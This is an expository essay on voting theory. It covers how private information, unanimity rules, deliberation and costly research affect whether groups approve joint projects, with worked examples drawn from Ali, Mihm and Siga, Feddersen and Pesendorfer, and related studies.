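*The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2025) shows how this suspicion works. Ann, Bella and Carol vote by majority on a project that gives two of them +2 and the third −3. Each is equally likely to be the loser, so each expects ⅔ × 2 − ⅓ × 3 = +⅓. All three would vote yes if nobody could learn anything more, and the two winners would outvote the loser if everyone knew who she was.

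Now suppose each voter privately learns her own payoff with probability λ, independently of the others. A voter votes yes if she learns that she would gain and no if she learns that she would lose. Suppose the other uninformed voters also vote no, and consider whether Ann, who is uninformed, should do the same.

Ann's vote matters only if the other two split. If Bella votes yes and Carol votes no, Bella must have learned that she gains, so the loser is either Ann or Carol. If λ is small, Carol probably knows as little as Ann does, and each is about equally likely to be the loser. An even chance of +2 or −3 is worth −0.5, so Ann votes no. More exactly, her chance of gaining is 1/(2 − λ), so she does best to vote no whenever λ is below 1/3.

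This is an equilibrium because no voter can do better by changing only her own vote. With λ = 0.1, the project passes only if both winners have learned their payoffs, which happens 1 percent of the time. Usually all three voters are uninformed and vote the project down, even though they would like it to pass.

There is also a better equilibrium, in which the uninformed vote yes and only an informed loser votes no. If the other two split, Ann can be sure she is a winner, so she votes yes and the project always passes.

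The bad equilibrium, in which the project fails, can exist even when most voters know their own payoffs. Ali and colleagues show that if two-thirds of a very large electorate would gain 2 and the rest would lose 3, this equilibrium exists for any λ below 2/3.

### When good news for others is bad news

In general, other parties' good news suggests that the project has many winners, which improves an uninformed party's prospects. But for any given number of winners, it also leaves fewer places among them for everyone else.

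To compare the two effects, let V(κ) be an uninformed party's expected payoff when κ of the others have received good news about their own payoffs and nobody has received bad news. Let t be the number of other yes votes that makes a party pivotal. Ali and colleagues call a problem adversely correlated if V(κ) is negative for at least one κ between 1 and t, and advantageously correlated otherwise. In the example, t is 1 and V(1) is −0.5, so the problem is adversely correlated.

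The main theorem applies when private information is rare and everyone expects to gain from the project. If the problem is adversely correlated, the project almost certainly fails in at least one equilibrium. If it is advantageously correlated, the project almost certainly passes in every equilibrium.

The first part is easy to prove when V(t) is negative. If the uninformed parties vote no, a pivotal party knows that t others have received good news. Because bad news is rare, it expects a payoff of about V(t), so it votes no too.

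Suppose V(t) is positive and κ is the largest number below t for which V(κ) is negative. Suppose also that, when uninformed, t − κ "sanguine" voters vote yes and the remaining "suspicious" voters vote no. When an uninformed suspicious voter is pivotal, most likely κ other suspicious voters have received good news, so she expects about V(κ), which is negative, and votes no. An uninformed sanguine voter has one fewer sanguine voter among the others, so κ + 1 suspicious voters must have received good news for her to be pivotal. She therefore expects about V(κ + 1), which is positive, and votes yes. There are too few sanguine voters to pass the project on their own.

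If V is positive at every κ, an uninformed party whose vote is pivotal expects a payoff close to an average of positive numbers, whatever strategy the others use. It therefore has no reason to vote no.

Ali and colleagues set up their model for majority rule, but they note that the theorem also holds for other thresholds. A higher threshold can only make adverse correlation more common, because V must then be positive at more values of κ. With n parties, unanimity requires V to be positive at every κ up to n − 1.

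### News about the total and news about who gains

Ali and colleagues prove that the problem is always advantageously correlated when the parties' news concerns only the number of winners, as a survey of an oil field's total reserves might. Bella's good news isn't about her in particular, so it is equally good news for Ann. The same holds whenever parties have identical interests, though such parties can still vote badly for other reasons.

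News that one party will gain can make the others expect to lose. Suppose that six of ten parties will gain 1 and the other four will lose 1.3. Each party expects 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.3 = +0.08. If one party learns that it will gain, only five of the remaining nine can be winners, so each of them now expects 5/9 × 1 − 4/9 × 1.3 = −0.02. Ali, Mihm and Siga use the same reasoning in their general proof in *Supplement to "The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking"*. When the number of winners is fixed, the parties' chances of winning must add up to that number, so if one party's chance rises, the others' must fall on average. If losses are large enough compared with gains, this makes the problem adversely correlated even though everyone expected to gain at the start.

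The problem is worse when a minority of voters are known to gain whenever anyone else does. These voters can safely support the project without knowing more, but an ordinary voter has to worry that the gains will go to them and to other ordinary voters with good news. The larger the privileged group, the lower her expected payoff when she is pivotal.

Ali and colleagues apply this to the US bank bailout of 2008. The House of Representatives rejected the bill on September 29, amid complaints that it would transfer money from taxpayers to Wall Street, and Congress passed it by October 3 after a stock market crash. Ali and colleagues suggest that the crash gave everyone news about the bailout's total benefit. This interpretation is plausible, but it doesn't test the theory. They acknowledge that their model leaves out other influences, including campaign contributions from the financial industry.

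Compensation can also help, since smaller losses make adverse correlation less likely. For example, a trade agreement might include retraining for workers who lose their jobs. In Ann, Bella and Carol's case, if each winner had to give the loser more than 1.5 after the launch, everyone would gain, so no one would have a reason to vote no. This works only if everyone can see who won and the winners keep their promise. Fernandez and Rodrik warn that once the winners know who they are, they may have the votes to cancel the payments.

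*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Ali and coauthors in which subjects reasoned better about a better-informed player when their interests conflicted than when they were aligned. Ali and coauthors describe subjects as distrusting informed partners whose interests conflicted with theirs, but failing to trust those who shared their interests. If voters behave similarly, they may reject some projects that the theory predicts will pass.

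### What happens when all three have a veto

Ali and colleagues work out the three-voter example only for majority rule. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, keeps the same payoffs but requires all three to consent.

Suppose first that the uninformed vote yes. An uninformed Ann is pivotal if Bella and Carol both vote yes. If Ann is the loser, which has probability 1/3, they are both winners and certainly vote yes. If Ann is a winner, which has probability 2/3, one of the others is the loser and votes yes only if she is uninformed, with probability 1 − λ. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a pivotal Ann is the loser is

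(1/3) / [1/3 + (2/3)(1 − λ)] = 1/(3 − 2λ).

Her expected payoff from the launch is 2 − 5/(3 − 2λ), which is negative if λ is above 1/4. So the uninformed can all vote yes in equilibrium only if λ is at most 1/4.

Now suppose the uninformed vote no. If Bella and Carol both vote yes, they must both have learned that they gain, so Ann is certainly the loser. Voting no is therefore strictly best for her for any positive λ. Since at most two parties can learn that they gain, the project never gets three yes votes.

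Above λ = 1/4, this is the only symmetric equilibrium in undominated strategies, meaning that parties who know their payoffs vote for what benefits them. Asymmetric strategies don't help. Ann has the least reason to worry about the others' consent if they always consent when uninformed, but even then she votes no when she is uninformed herself. So the three parties never launch the project, even though each expected to gain 1/3 from it.

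The table gives the probability of a launch for different values of λ. The last column assumes that everyone sees whatever anyone learns. Because the project's total payoff is always 1, each party's expected payoff is one-third of the probability shown.

| λ | Uninformed vote yes | Uninformed vote no | All information is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.42 |
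| 0.30 | not an equilibrium | 0 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | not an equilibrium | 0 | 0.13 |

When λ is at most 1/4, the parties could avoid the bad outcome by coordinating on the better equilibrium. Ali and colleagues argue that we shouldn't assume voters can do this, especially in a large electorate. This objection is weaker for three firms negotiating in one room. One of them could propose that everyone vote yes unless they know they will lose, and each would have a good reason to follow the proposal.

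When λ is above 1/4, coordination isn't enough, but making all information public would help. With probability (1 − λ)³, no party is informed, and they would all learn this and consent. Asking the parties what they know wouldn't have the same effect, because a party that knows it will gain would claim to be uninformed. If it told the truth, each of the other two would face an even chance of losing 3 and would veto the project. Because revealing that a party will gain leads to a veto, publicity does harm when λ is small and the parties can reach the better equilibrium. With λ = 0.1, it reduces the chance of a launch from 0.90 to 0.73.

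Full information would not get the project approved either. If everyone knows who will lose, she vetoes it unless the winners can pay her. This differs from majority rule, where private information can block a project that fully informed voters would pass. In this example, private information blocks only a gamble that all three parties would have accepted when none of them knew who would lose.

But private information can also make unanimity block projects that harm nobody. Suppose that, on average, 3 out of every 12 projects have no loser and give all three parties +2, while the other 9 have one loser as before.

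- Before any news, Ann gains in 3 + 6 = 9 of the 12 cases and expects 0.75.
- Bella gains in 9 cases, and Ann also gains in 6 of those. Good news for Bella therefore lowers Ann's chance of gaining to 2/3 and her expected payoff to 0.33.
- Bella and Carol both gain in 6 cases, and Ann gains in only 3 of those. Good news for both lowers her expected payoff to −0.5.

Under majority rule, the only effect that matters is how one other party's good news changes an uninformed party's expected payoff. This makes the problem advantageously correlated, and the project almost always passes when parties rarely know their payoffs. Under unanimity, the effect of good news for both other parties also matters, so the problem is adversely correlated and there is an equilibrium in which uninformed parties vote no. In that equilibrium, the parties launch the project only if all three know their payoffs and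 none would lose. If each party has a 10% chance of knowing its payoff (λ = 0.1), this happens one time in 4,000, whereas fully informed parties would launch the project one time in four.

### When the other party chose the project

A party may also be suspicious of a project because someone else chose it. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) study a proposer who knows which policies are feasible and picks one, and a responder whose approval he needs. In their example, a policy with characteristic x gives the proposer x and the responder 2 − x. The characteristics are drawn independently from an exponential distribution with mean 1, so each side would expect to gain 1 from a policy picked at random.

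If the responder can never evaluate the policy, the proposer picks the feasible policy with the highest x. With K feasible policies, the highest x averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is 1.83 for three policies and 2.08 for four. So the responder accepts if there are at most three feasible policies and rejects if there are four or more, because she would expect to lose.

Now suppose there are eight feasible policies and the responder has a 1/4 chance of being able to evaluate the one proposed. The proposer must weigh the gain from a greedy proposal against the risk that she will recognize it. In the only equilibrium, he proposes a policy that benefits both sides 84 percent of the time. But a responder who can't evaluate the proposal accepts it only 17 percent of the time, and about two-thirds of all proposals fail. If she accepted more often, the proposer would make greedy proposals more often.

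The proposer would do better if a lottery picked the policy instead of him. His expected payoff would rise from 0.58 to 0.90, and the responder's from 0.10 to 1.03. Requiring him to offer two policies instead of one can also help. A responder who can never evaluate the policies and picks one at random then accepts when there are up to six feasible policies, instead of up to three. But when there are many feasible policies, a short menu can backfire. The proposer can include one policy that benefits both sides, in case the responder is informed, and fill the rest of the menu with policies that benefit only him, so an uninformed responder rejects the whole menu.

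Both sides also gain if the responder is more likely to be able to evaluate proposals, up to the point at which she always accepts proposals she can't evaluate. But in the three-party example under unanimity, better private information makes agreement harder, because Ann, Bella and Carol have only one project to vote on, and it usually or always has a loser who will veto it if she finds out she would lose. The proposer, by contrast, can choose a policy that benefits both sides, and a responder who can recognize it will approve it.

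## What happens when the parties want the same thing but hold different evidence?

In the previous section, a project that suited some parties could hurt the rest, so they had reason to distrust one another. Now suppose three firms with identical interests are considering a joint venture that will earn each firm +1 if the market is good and −1 if it is bad, and both states are equally likely. Each firm has its own market report, which is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. The firms would all make the same choice if they could read all three reports, but they have to vote without discussing them.

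Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer analyzed this problem in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). In their model, the parties are jurors, launching the project means convicting, and keeping the status quo means acquitting. They found that, compared with majority rule, requiring unanimity can make a jury more likely to convict the innocent and also more likely to acquit the guilty. The same mathematics applies outside the courtroom, and Duggan and Martinelli give the example of a company board voting on an investment in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (1998).

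### Saying yes on bad news

Suppose every firm votes yes if its own report is good and no if it is bad. A firm with a bad report can change the outcome only if the other two vote yes, which means that both have good reports. Its bad report cancels one of the good ones, so the three reports together are equivalent to a single good report, and the venture is good with probability 0.7. The firm should therefore vote yes. So honest voting, which is always best with private values, is not an equilibrium here.

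But the firms can't all say yes regardless of their reports either. If the other two always consent, a firm with a bad report learns nothing from their consent. It still sees a 0.3 chance that the venture is good, so it should say no. In equilibrium, a firm with a bad report therefore sometimes says yes, with a probability that makes any other firm with a bad report indifferent between yes and no.

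To find this probability for n parties, let p be the accuracy of a report and σ the chance that a party with a bad report says yes. A party with a good report always says yes. The chance that any one party says yes is then

- y_G = p + (1 − p)σ if the project is good, and
- y_B = (1 − p) + pσ if it is bad.

A party with a bad report is indifferent when a good and a bad project are equally likely, given its report and the consent of all the others:

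(1 − p) × y_G^(n−1) = p × y_B^(n−1).

The ratio y_G/y_B must therefore equal r = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(n−1)). Substituting the two expressions above and solving for σ gives

σ = (p − r(1 − p)) / (rp − (1 − p)).

With three firms and p = 0.7, r is the square root of 7/3, or 1.53, and σ is 0.314. Each firm votes yes with probability 0.794 if the venture is good and 0.520 if it is bad. All three must vote yes, so a good venture passes with probability 0.794³ = 0.50 and a bad one with probability 0.520³ = 0.14. If all three voted honestly, these probabilities would be 0.34 and 0.027.

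Strategic voting launches more bad ventures than honest voting, but the firms still gain from it on balance. Each firm's expected payoff is half the difference between the two probabilities, which is 0.18 in equilibrium and 0.16 under honest voting. Honest voting rarely launches a bad venture, but it also rejects about two-thirds of the good ones. The bigger concern for the firms is that any one of them, deciding alone on its own report, would expect 0.20, so adding two more reports through a unanimous vote leaves every firm slightly worse off.

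### Larger groups

As the group grows, a party with bad news becomes more willing to say yes, since more of the others have apparently seen good news. σ approaches 1, but each such party's chance of saying no falls only as fast as the number of parties grows, so some chance of a veto remains. The probability that a bad project passes tends to ((1 − p)/p)^(p/(2p−1)), and the probability that a good one passes tends to ((1 − p)/p)^((1−p)/(2p−1)). For p = 0.7, these are 0.23 and 0.53.

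The table compares this with a rule that requires more than half of the parties to say yes (2 of 3, 4 of 6, 7 of 12). Honest voting is an equilibrium under that rule, because a pivotal party knows that the other reports are nearly balanced, so it is reasonable for its own report to decide the outcome.

| Parties | Chance of yes on bad news, unanimity | Bad project passes, unanimity | Good project passes, unanimity | Expected payoff, unanimity | Bad project passes, majority | Good project passes, majority | Expected payoff, majority |
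|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| 12 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Very many | near 1 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's more surprising claim, that unanimity lets through more bad projects than majority rule, holds here for groups of six and twelve, but in a group of three unanimity lets through fewer. In every row, unanimity also rejects far more good projects.

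The result also depends on how large the loss from a bad venture is relative to the gain from a good one. In a group of three honest voters, a pivotal firm with a bad report faces odds of 7 to 3 that the venture is good, so it votes no if the loss is more than 7/3 of the gain. Honest voting is then an equilibrium again. In a group of twelve, the pivotal firm would be weighing its one bad report against eleven good ones, and it would vote no only if the loss were more than about 4,800 times the gain.

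In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007), Feddersen describes a juror who reasons like this as delegating the decision to the rest of the group. He calls the model "an abstract mathematical model and not a claim about how people actually reason", and says it does not by itself justify abolishing unanimous verdicts. Two reasons for caution are that real juries and boards talk before they vote, and that real evidence is rarely just "good" or "bad".

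### Stronger and weaker evidence

The second simplification is why parties in the model have to randomize. Duggan and Martinelli remove it by letting each party's evidence take any value on a scale, with higher values pointing more strongly to a good project. Each party then says yes if its evidence is above a cutoff and no otherwise. Almost no party is indifferent between the two, so none needs to randomize. In the three-firm example, the 31 percent who say yes on bad news would be the firms whose bad reports were mildest.

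The cutoff falls as the rule requires more yes votes. In one of their examples, each party's signal follows an exponential distribution, with a mean of 1 if the project is good and ½ if it is bad, and the odds are still even and the stakes equal. A party deciding alone should say yes if its signal is above 0.69. With n parties under unanimity, each uses a cutoff of 0.69/n, so each of twelve parties says yes to any signal above 0.058. The lower cutoff exactly offsets the larger number of vetoes, so a good project passes half the time and a bad one a quarter of the time, regardless of the number of parties. The additional parties' evidence therefore does not improve the decision.

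Duggan and Martinelli prove that this weakness is general. As the group grows, the chance of a mistake goes to zero under any rule that requires a fixed fraction of yes votes below 100 percent, but it stays above zero under unanimity. They also give a condition under which a project that passes is more likely to be bad under unanimity than under any lower threshold, and the exponential example meets it.

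Their proof assumes a limit on how strong one party's evidence against the project can be, and a veto can be useful when that limit does not hold. Suppose each party has an independent 20 percent chance of finding a fatal flaw in a bad project, and nobody ever finds one in a good project. Each party can then say yes unless it has found a flaw. With ten parties, every good project passes, and a bad one passes only if all ten miss the flaw, which has probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. A pivotal party has no reason to second-guess itself, because proof of a flaw outweighs any number of favorable reports. Unanimity therefore suits groups whose members look for decisive objections, and works badly when each member has only a weak general impression.

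### Second opinions

Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replies that Feddersen and Pesendorfer left out two features of real trials, the possibility of a mistrial and discussion among the jurors. He shows that with either one, honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then leads to fewer errors than any other rule.

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, a single vote to acquit sets the defendant free. But according to Povilonis (2026), 49 American states require a unanimous jury both to convict and to acquit in serious criminal cases, so a divided jury leads to a mistrial. The prosecution may then be able to try the case again.

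In the three-firm example, suppose that three yes votes launch the venture, three no votes end it, and after any other result a new group of three considers it with fresh reports, at no cost. If everyone votes honestly, a good venture eventually passes with probability 0.343/(0.343 + 0.027) = 0.93, and a bad one with probability 0.07.

When a party has a bad report and the other two have good ones, launching at once is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while handing the decision to a new group is worth 0.7 × 0.93 − 0.3 × 0.07 = 0.63. The party prefers to vote no, because a no vote now leads to a second opinion instead of ending a venture that is probably good. If the other two also have bad reports, the party gains nothing by voting yes, which would only keep open a venture that is very probably bad, so it votes honestly in both cases.

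This defense works less well for joint projects than for trials. A court can replace a deadlocked jury, but a joint venture needs the consent of its particular parties, and if one of them refuses, the status quo usually stays. The parties could imitate a mistrial by agreeing in advance to do a new round of research after a split vote. They would have to pay for the research, though, and in the example above a decision takes 2.7 rounds on average.

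### Talking before the vote

Discussion is an easier remedy. Coughlan models it as a straw poll, a nonbinding vote whose result everyone sees before the final vote. If the three firms report honestly in the poll, they all learn how many reports are good. All three then want to launch if at least two reports are good, and none do otherwise, so the final vote is unanimous either way. A good venture passes with probability 0.78 and a bad one with probability 0.22, the same as under majority rule, and each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.18 to 0.28.

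No firm has a reason to lie in this poll, because a false report could only push the group away from the decision the firm would want if it knew everyone's evidence. The bad results for unanimity therefore arise only when the parties cannot communicate or want different things.

One poll is enough because each firm has only one of two possible signals to report. Duggan and Martinelli point out that a finite number of straw votes can share all the evidence if it takes finitely many values, but not if it varies continuously. They think the continuous model better describes a juror with a subtle impression of a witness. But people can say more than yes or no in a discussion, so this limitation seems modest for a board that has time to talk.

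Disagreement about how much evidence is enough is more serious. Suppose some firms are cautious and want to launch only if all three reports are good, while others are bold and want to launch if at least one is. They agree about what makes a venture good and differ only in their tolerance for risk. Coughlan shows that if everyone knows who is cautious and who is bold, and the two groups would sometimes disagree even after seeing all the evidence, then the firms can't all be honest in the straw poll under any voting rule.

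In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005) ask what happens if each party knows only its own attitude. Their answer depends on the voting rule and contradicts the common belief that a veto encourages people to speak frankly.

Suppose that, under unanimity, a bold firm with a bad report claims to have a good one. The lie changes the result only when the other two reports are good and at least one of the other firms is cautious. In that case two of the three reports are good, so the bold firm wants to launch and benefits from the lie. If the poll shows instead that the other two reports are bad, the bold firm no longer wants the venture, but it can veto it, so it loses nothing by lying.

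Under majority rule the same lie is dangerous. It helps if the other two firms are cautious and have good reports. But if both of them are bold and have bad reports, the lie persuades them to launch a venture that has no good report behind it, and the liar can't stop them with one vote. Let q be the chance that any other firm is cautious. Austen-Smith and Feddersen find that a bold firm with a bad report tells the truth if

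((1 − q)/q)² ≥ p(1 − p) / ((1 − p)³ + p³).

A symmetric condition applies to a cautious firm with a good report. With 70 percent accurate reports, both conditions hold if q is between 0.43 and 0.57. With 90 percent accurate reports, they hold if q is between 0.26 and 0.74. More accurate reports widen the range because a firm with a bad report then expects the others to have bad reports too, which is when the lie backfires.

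So uncertainty about the others' attitudes can keep everyone honest under majority rule, but not under unanimity. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that all parties can reveal all their evidence before a unanimous vote only if everyone knows that the parties would never disagree once they had seen all of it. It follows that if a fully honest debate is possible under unanimity, it is possible under every other voting threshold.

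This theorem is about revealing everything, and talk can still be useful when people have vetoes. Gerardi and Yariv (2006), in *Deliberative Voting*, describe earlier work by Doraszelski, Gerardi and Squintani in which two parties with private preferences talk and then vote. The parties share some, but not all, of their information and benefit from doing so.

The theorem also treats discussion as cheap talk. Suppose instead that a firm can show its report to the others but can't forge one. If a bold firm shows nothing, the others will infer that its report is bad. Under unanimity, a cautious firm has no reason to hide a good report, since it can still veto a venture with too little support, so all the evidence comes out. Under majority rule, the cautious firm might withhold a good report for fear that two bold firms would launch on the strength of it alone. Documents, which most commercial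 partners have, can therefore reverse the comparison between the two rules.

### When the threshold stops mattering

Gerardi and Yariv allow any discussion procedure, with any number of rounds and public or private messages, and ask which decisions a group could reach under each threshold. They find that every threshold from 2 yes votes up to n − 1 permits the same set of outcomes, and that unanimity permits only some of them.

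The proof uses a mediator. The parties report what they know to the mediator, who works out a decision and tells everyone to vote for it. If all the others obey, no single party can change the result under any of the intermediate thresholds, so none gains by disobeying. Whether the parties report honestly depends on how their reports affect the decision, not on the number of votes required. Any plan that works when 2 votes are enough therefore also works when n − 1 are needed.

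Unanimity is different because any party can still refuse after the mediator recommends launching the project. The plan must therefore also ensure that each party expects to gain from the launch, given its own type and the recommendation. With the status quo set at zero, this is the same participation constraint that caused so much trouble for side payments.

The condition isn't always hard to meet. In one of Gerardi and Yariv's examples, four parties have signals that are 75 percent accurate. Two will accept a project that is at least 40 percent likely to be good, and the other two require 60 percent. Without discussion, the group can follow the rule "launch if at least two of the first three signals are good" when a launch requires two votes, but not when it requires three, because the fourth party would then always have to vote yes and would refuse. With discussion, the group can follow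 the rule under either threshold and also under unanimity, since even a party with a bad signal and a 60 percent standard would expect to gain from a launch when told that the others' evidence favored it.

The equivalence is slightly artificial because it compares what groups could do and doesn't predict what they will do. It also allows people to vote for outcomes they dislike because their votes don't matter. Gerardi and Yariv give the example of twelve jurors with no private information, nine of whom prefer to acquit. If conviction requires anywhere from 2 to 11 votes, the jury could in principle settle on either verdict. But if all the jurors vote for the verdict they prefer, the jury convicts when three votes are enough and acquits when it needs four. Gerardi and Yariv show that the equivalence survives this objection as long as no party is a partisan, meaning that the right evidence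 could change anyone's mind. This assumption is reasonable for a jury that lawyers have screened, but less so for a negotiation in which one side has already made up its mind.

### Experiments

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the jury model in the laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Subjects in groups of three or six had to guess which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Each subject privately saw one ball, which matched the jar's color with probability 0.7. Some groups decided by majority, and others needed unanimity to choose one of the two colors. Some groups also held a straw poll before voting.

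Many subjects voted strategically. Under unanimity without a straw poll, subjects whose ball pointed to the status quo voted against it about 36 percent of the time in groups of three and about 48 percent in groups of six. The model predicts 31 and 65 percent. Subjects therefore changed their votes in the direction the model predicts, but by less than predicted in the larger groups.

The groups' decisions fit the theory less well. Contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction, groups made the mistake of "convicting the innocent" less often under unanimity than under majority rule. It helps explain this that a fairly small departure from the equilibrium can change the result substantially when every member must say yes. In a group of six, if parties with bad news say yes 48 percent of the time instead of the equilibrium 65 percent, the chance that a bad project passes falls from 0.19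 to 0.07, and the chance that a good one passes falls from 0.52 to 0.36. People with good news who mistakenly say no add to the effect, since a single no stops a project. In practice, unanimity may therefore block more projects, both bad and good, than the model predicts.

According to Gerardi and Yariv's summary of the experiment, subjects in the straw polls tended to reveal what they had seen, though less fully than Coughlan's model predicts. Since these subjects had identical interests, the kind of lying that Austen-Smith and Feddersen describe can't explain the shortfall. Some people apparently hold back or make mistakes even when honesty wouldn't hurt them.

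Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, varied subjects' interests from fully shared to conflicting and compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity. When subjects couldn't talk, the rules led to significantly different outcomes, in line with the theory. Letting them talk shrank these differences considerably and improved the groups' decisions under all three rules. Talking helped even when interests conflicted, when, in theory, people have the most reason to mislead one another.

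Frank discussion might still be too slow if everyone has to agree at the end. Buchanan and Tullock's main worry about unanimity was the time and trouble of reaching a decision. Gerardi and Yariv cite an experiment by Alan Blinder and John Morgan in which groups discussed a statistical puzzle and a monetary policy problem before deciding. Groups that needed unanimity did not take significantly longer to decide than groups that needed a majority. But the members of both had nothing to bargain over, so no one could gain by holding out.

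## When will a party pay to learn what the project is worth to it?

The firms in the previous section got their market reports for free, but real parties usually have to pay for information. A firm might hire an engineer to check whether its own plant can make the new product, or commission a study of the market that all the partners hope to enter.

The engineer's report protects the firm that pays for it, and affects the others only if it leads to a veto. The market study helps every partner, so each would rather someone else paid for it. As a result, parties with vetoes tend to do too much research into their own payoffs and too little into facts that matter to everyone.

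### Learning about one's own payoff

Suppose each party gains 1 from a project with probability 0.8 and loses 2 with probability 0.2, independently of the others. Its expected payoff from the project is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Before the vote, it can pay 0.1 to learn privately whether it would gain or lose.

A party that doesn't learn votes yes, because it expects to gain and the others' votes give no information about its payoff. A party that learns votes no if it would lose. Learning therefore changes the outcome only if the party would lose and all the others consent, and it then saves the party 2. The party would lose with probability 0.2, so if all the others consent with probability Q, learning is worth 0.2 × 2 × Q = 0.4Q. This exceeds the cost of learning, 0.1, if Q is above 1/4, and the party then pays to learn.

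With two parties, Q is at least 0.8, so both learn. The project passes with probability 0.8² = 0.64, and each party expects 0.64 − 0.10 = 0.54. If neither could learn, each would expect 0.40, so both gain from being able to learn.

With ten parties, they can't all learn in equilibrium, because Q would then be 0.8⁹ = 0.13 and each would rather save the fee. Nor can they all stay ignorant, because Q would be 1. If they all behave alike, each learns with a probability x that makes it indifferent:

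(1 − 0.2x)⁹ = 1/4, which gives x = 0.71.

The project passes with probability (1 − 0.2x)¹⁰ = 0.21. A party that doesn't learn what the project is worth to it expects 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.10, and a party that learns expects the same amount. Each of the ten would expect 0.40 if nobody could learn.

| Parties | Chance that each learns | Chance of a launch | Expected payoff per party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
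| 3 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The chance to learn is harmful in larger groups because a party that learns ignores the losses its veto imposes on the others. Suppose nobody is learning and one party starts. It gains 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. But one time in five it vetoes a project from which every other party expected 0.4, so each of the others loses 0.08 on average. Their combined loss is smaller than the learner's gain if there is only one other party, but with nine it is 0.72, more than twice the gain. Most of the vetoed projects are also worthwhile for the group, since ten parties gain in total whenever at most three of them lose, which happens 88 percent of the time.

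Making learning more expensive helps the parties. If it were free, all ten would learn and each would expect 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11. At a price of 0.2, each party learns less often and expects 0.20, and at any price above 0.4 nobody learns and everyone expects 0.40. The parties would be willing to promise one another not to learn, but when learning is private, each can gain by breaking the promise.

Parties can also learn by waiting. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Ginzburg 2024) gives the example of two regions that must both agree to share the cost of a railway. A firm will then open a factory in one of them, but it hasn't announced which. Once the firm announces its choice, the region that loses out will veto the railway from then on.

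In a simple case of this model, the factory is worth 1, the railway costs each region 0.3, each region is equally likely to get the factory, and only an announcement in favor of region A can come early. If the regions approve the railway at once, each expects 0.2. But region B gains by waiting, because an early announcement would let it avoid paying for the railway when A gets the factory. Each month without news makes A more pessimistic, and A will withdraw its support once its chance of getting the factory falls below 0.3. If both regions are patient, B agrees just before A would withdraw. The railway then passes with probability 0.71, A expects 0 and B expects 0.29, so their total is less than the 0.4 they would expect from immediate approval.

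If the railway cost each region 0.4 instead, A would lose patience sooner, B would have to agree sooner, and the railway would pass with probability 0.83. Ginzburg finds that in many situations this makes a worse project more likely to pass, and that the regions often do better with a deadline.

A group deciding together whether to learn may choose not to, even if the information is free. Ginzburg and Guerra (2017), in *When Collective Ignorance is Bliss*, find that a committee votes against learning the state of the world if the members whose choice depends on it are more divided than those who have already made up their minds. They confirmed this in a laboratory experiment. But a group can refuse only information it controls, such as an official study, and can't stop a party from asking its own engineer.

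### Paying for a fact that matters to everyone

If the three firms from the earlier example share their 70 percent accurate market reports, each firm expects 0.20 with one report and 0.284 with three. A second report alone adds nothing, because if it disagrees with the first, the firms are back at even odds.

If two firms already have reports, a third is worth 0.084 to each firm and 0.25 to all three together. If reports cost 0.1 each, buying all three leaves the firms with a total of 0.55, compared with 0.50 if they buy only one. But no firm will pay 0.1 for a third report worth 0.084 to it. In equilibrium, one firm buys a report and the other two rely on it. *Decision-making in Committees* (Li and Suen, 2009) calls this the free-rider problem and notes that it can get worse as a committee grows.

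Unanimity makes the problem worse if the firms can't talk. In the voting equilibrium of the previous section, a firm with a bad report is indifferent between voting yes and voting no. It would do equally well by always voting yes, so the report is worth nothing to it, and it won't pay even a small price for one.

Suppose reports now cost 0.05. Under majority rule, all three firms buy one, and each expects 0.23. Under unanimity, if they all behave alike, each buys a report with probability 0.46, votes yes if it hasn't bought one, and expects 0.14. They would do better if one firm bought a report and the others always voted yes. The buyer would expect 0.15 and the others 0.20, but all three would still do worse than under majority rule. If the firms can share their reports before voting, the difference between the rules disappears, as it did when the reports were free.

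Adding members doesn't necessarily help, even when the group makes the best use of what its members report. Koriyama and Szentes (2009) find in *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that every member gathers information as long as the committee doesn't exceed a certain size. According to Li and Suen, the best committee is that size or one member larger, and the loss from making it too large is fairly small.

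### How many yes votes to require

In *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, Persico (2004) studies how to design a committee whose identical members must pay for information before they vote. The designer chooses the number of members and the number of yes votes needed to change the status quo. Persico finds that unanimity, or a rule close to it, can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough, regardless of the members' preferences and the cost of information. In an earlier version, *Consensus and the Accuracy of Signals*, Persico (2000) finds that the result also holds when the members differ.

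For example, suppose good and bad projects are equally likely, and each member loses 20 times as much from a bad project as they gain from a good one. The committee should launch only if, given the evidence, the odds that the project is good are better than 20 to 1.

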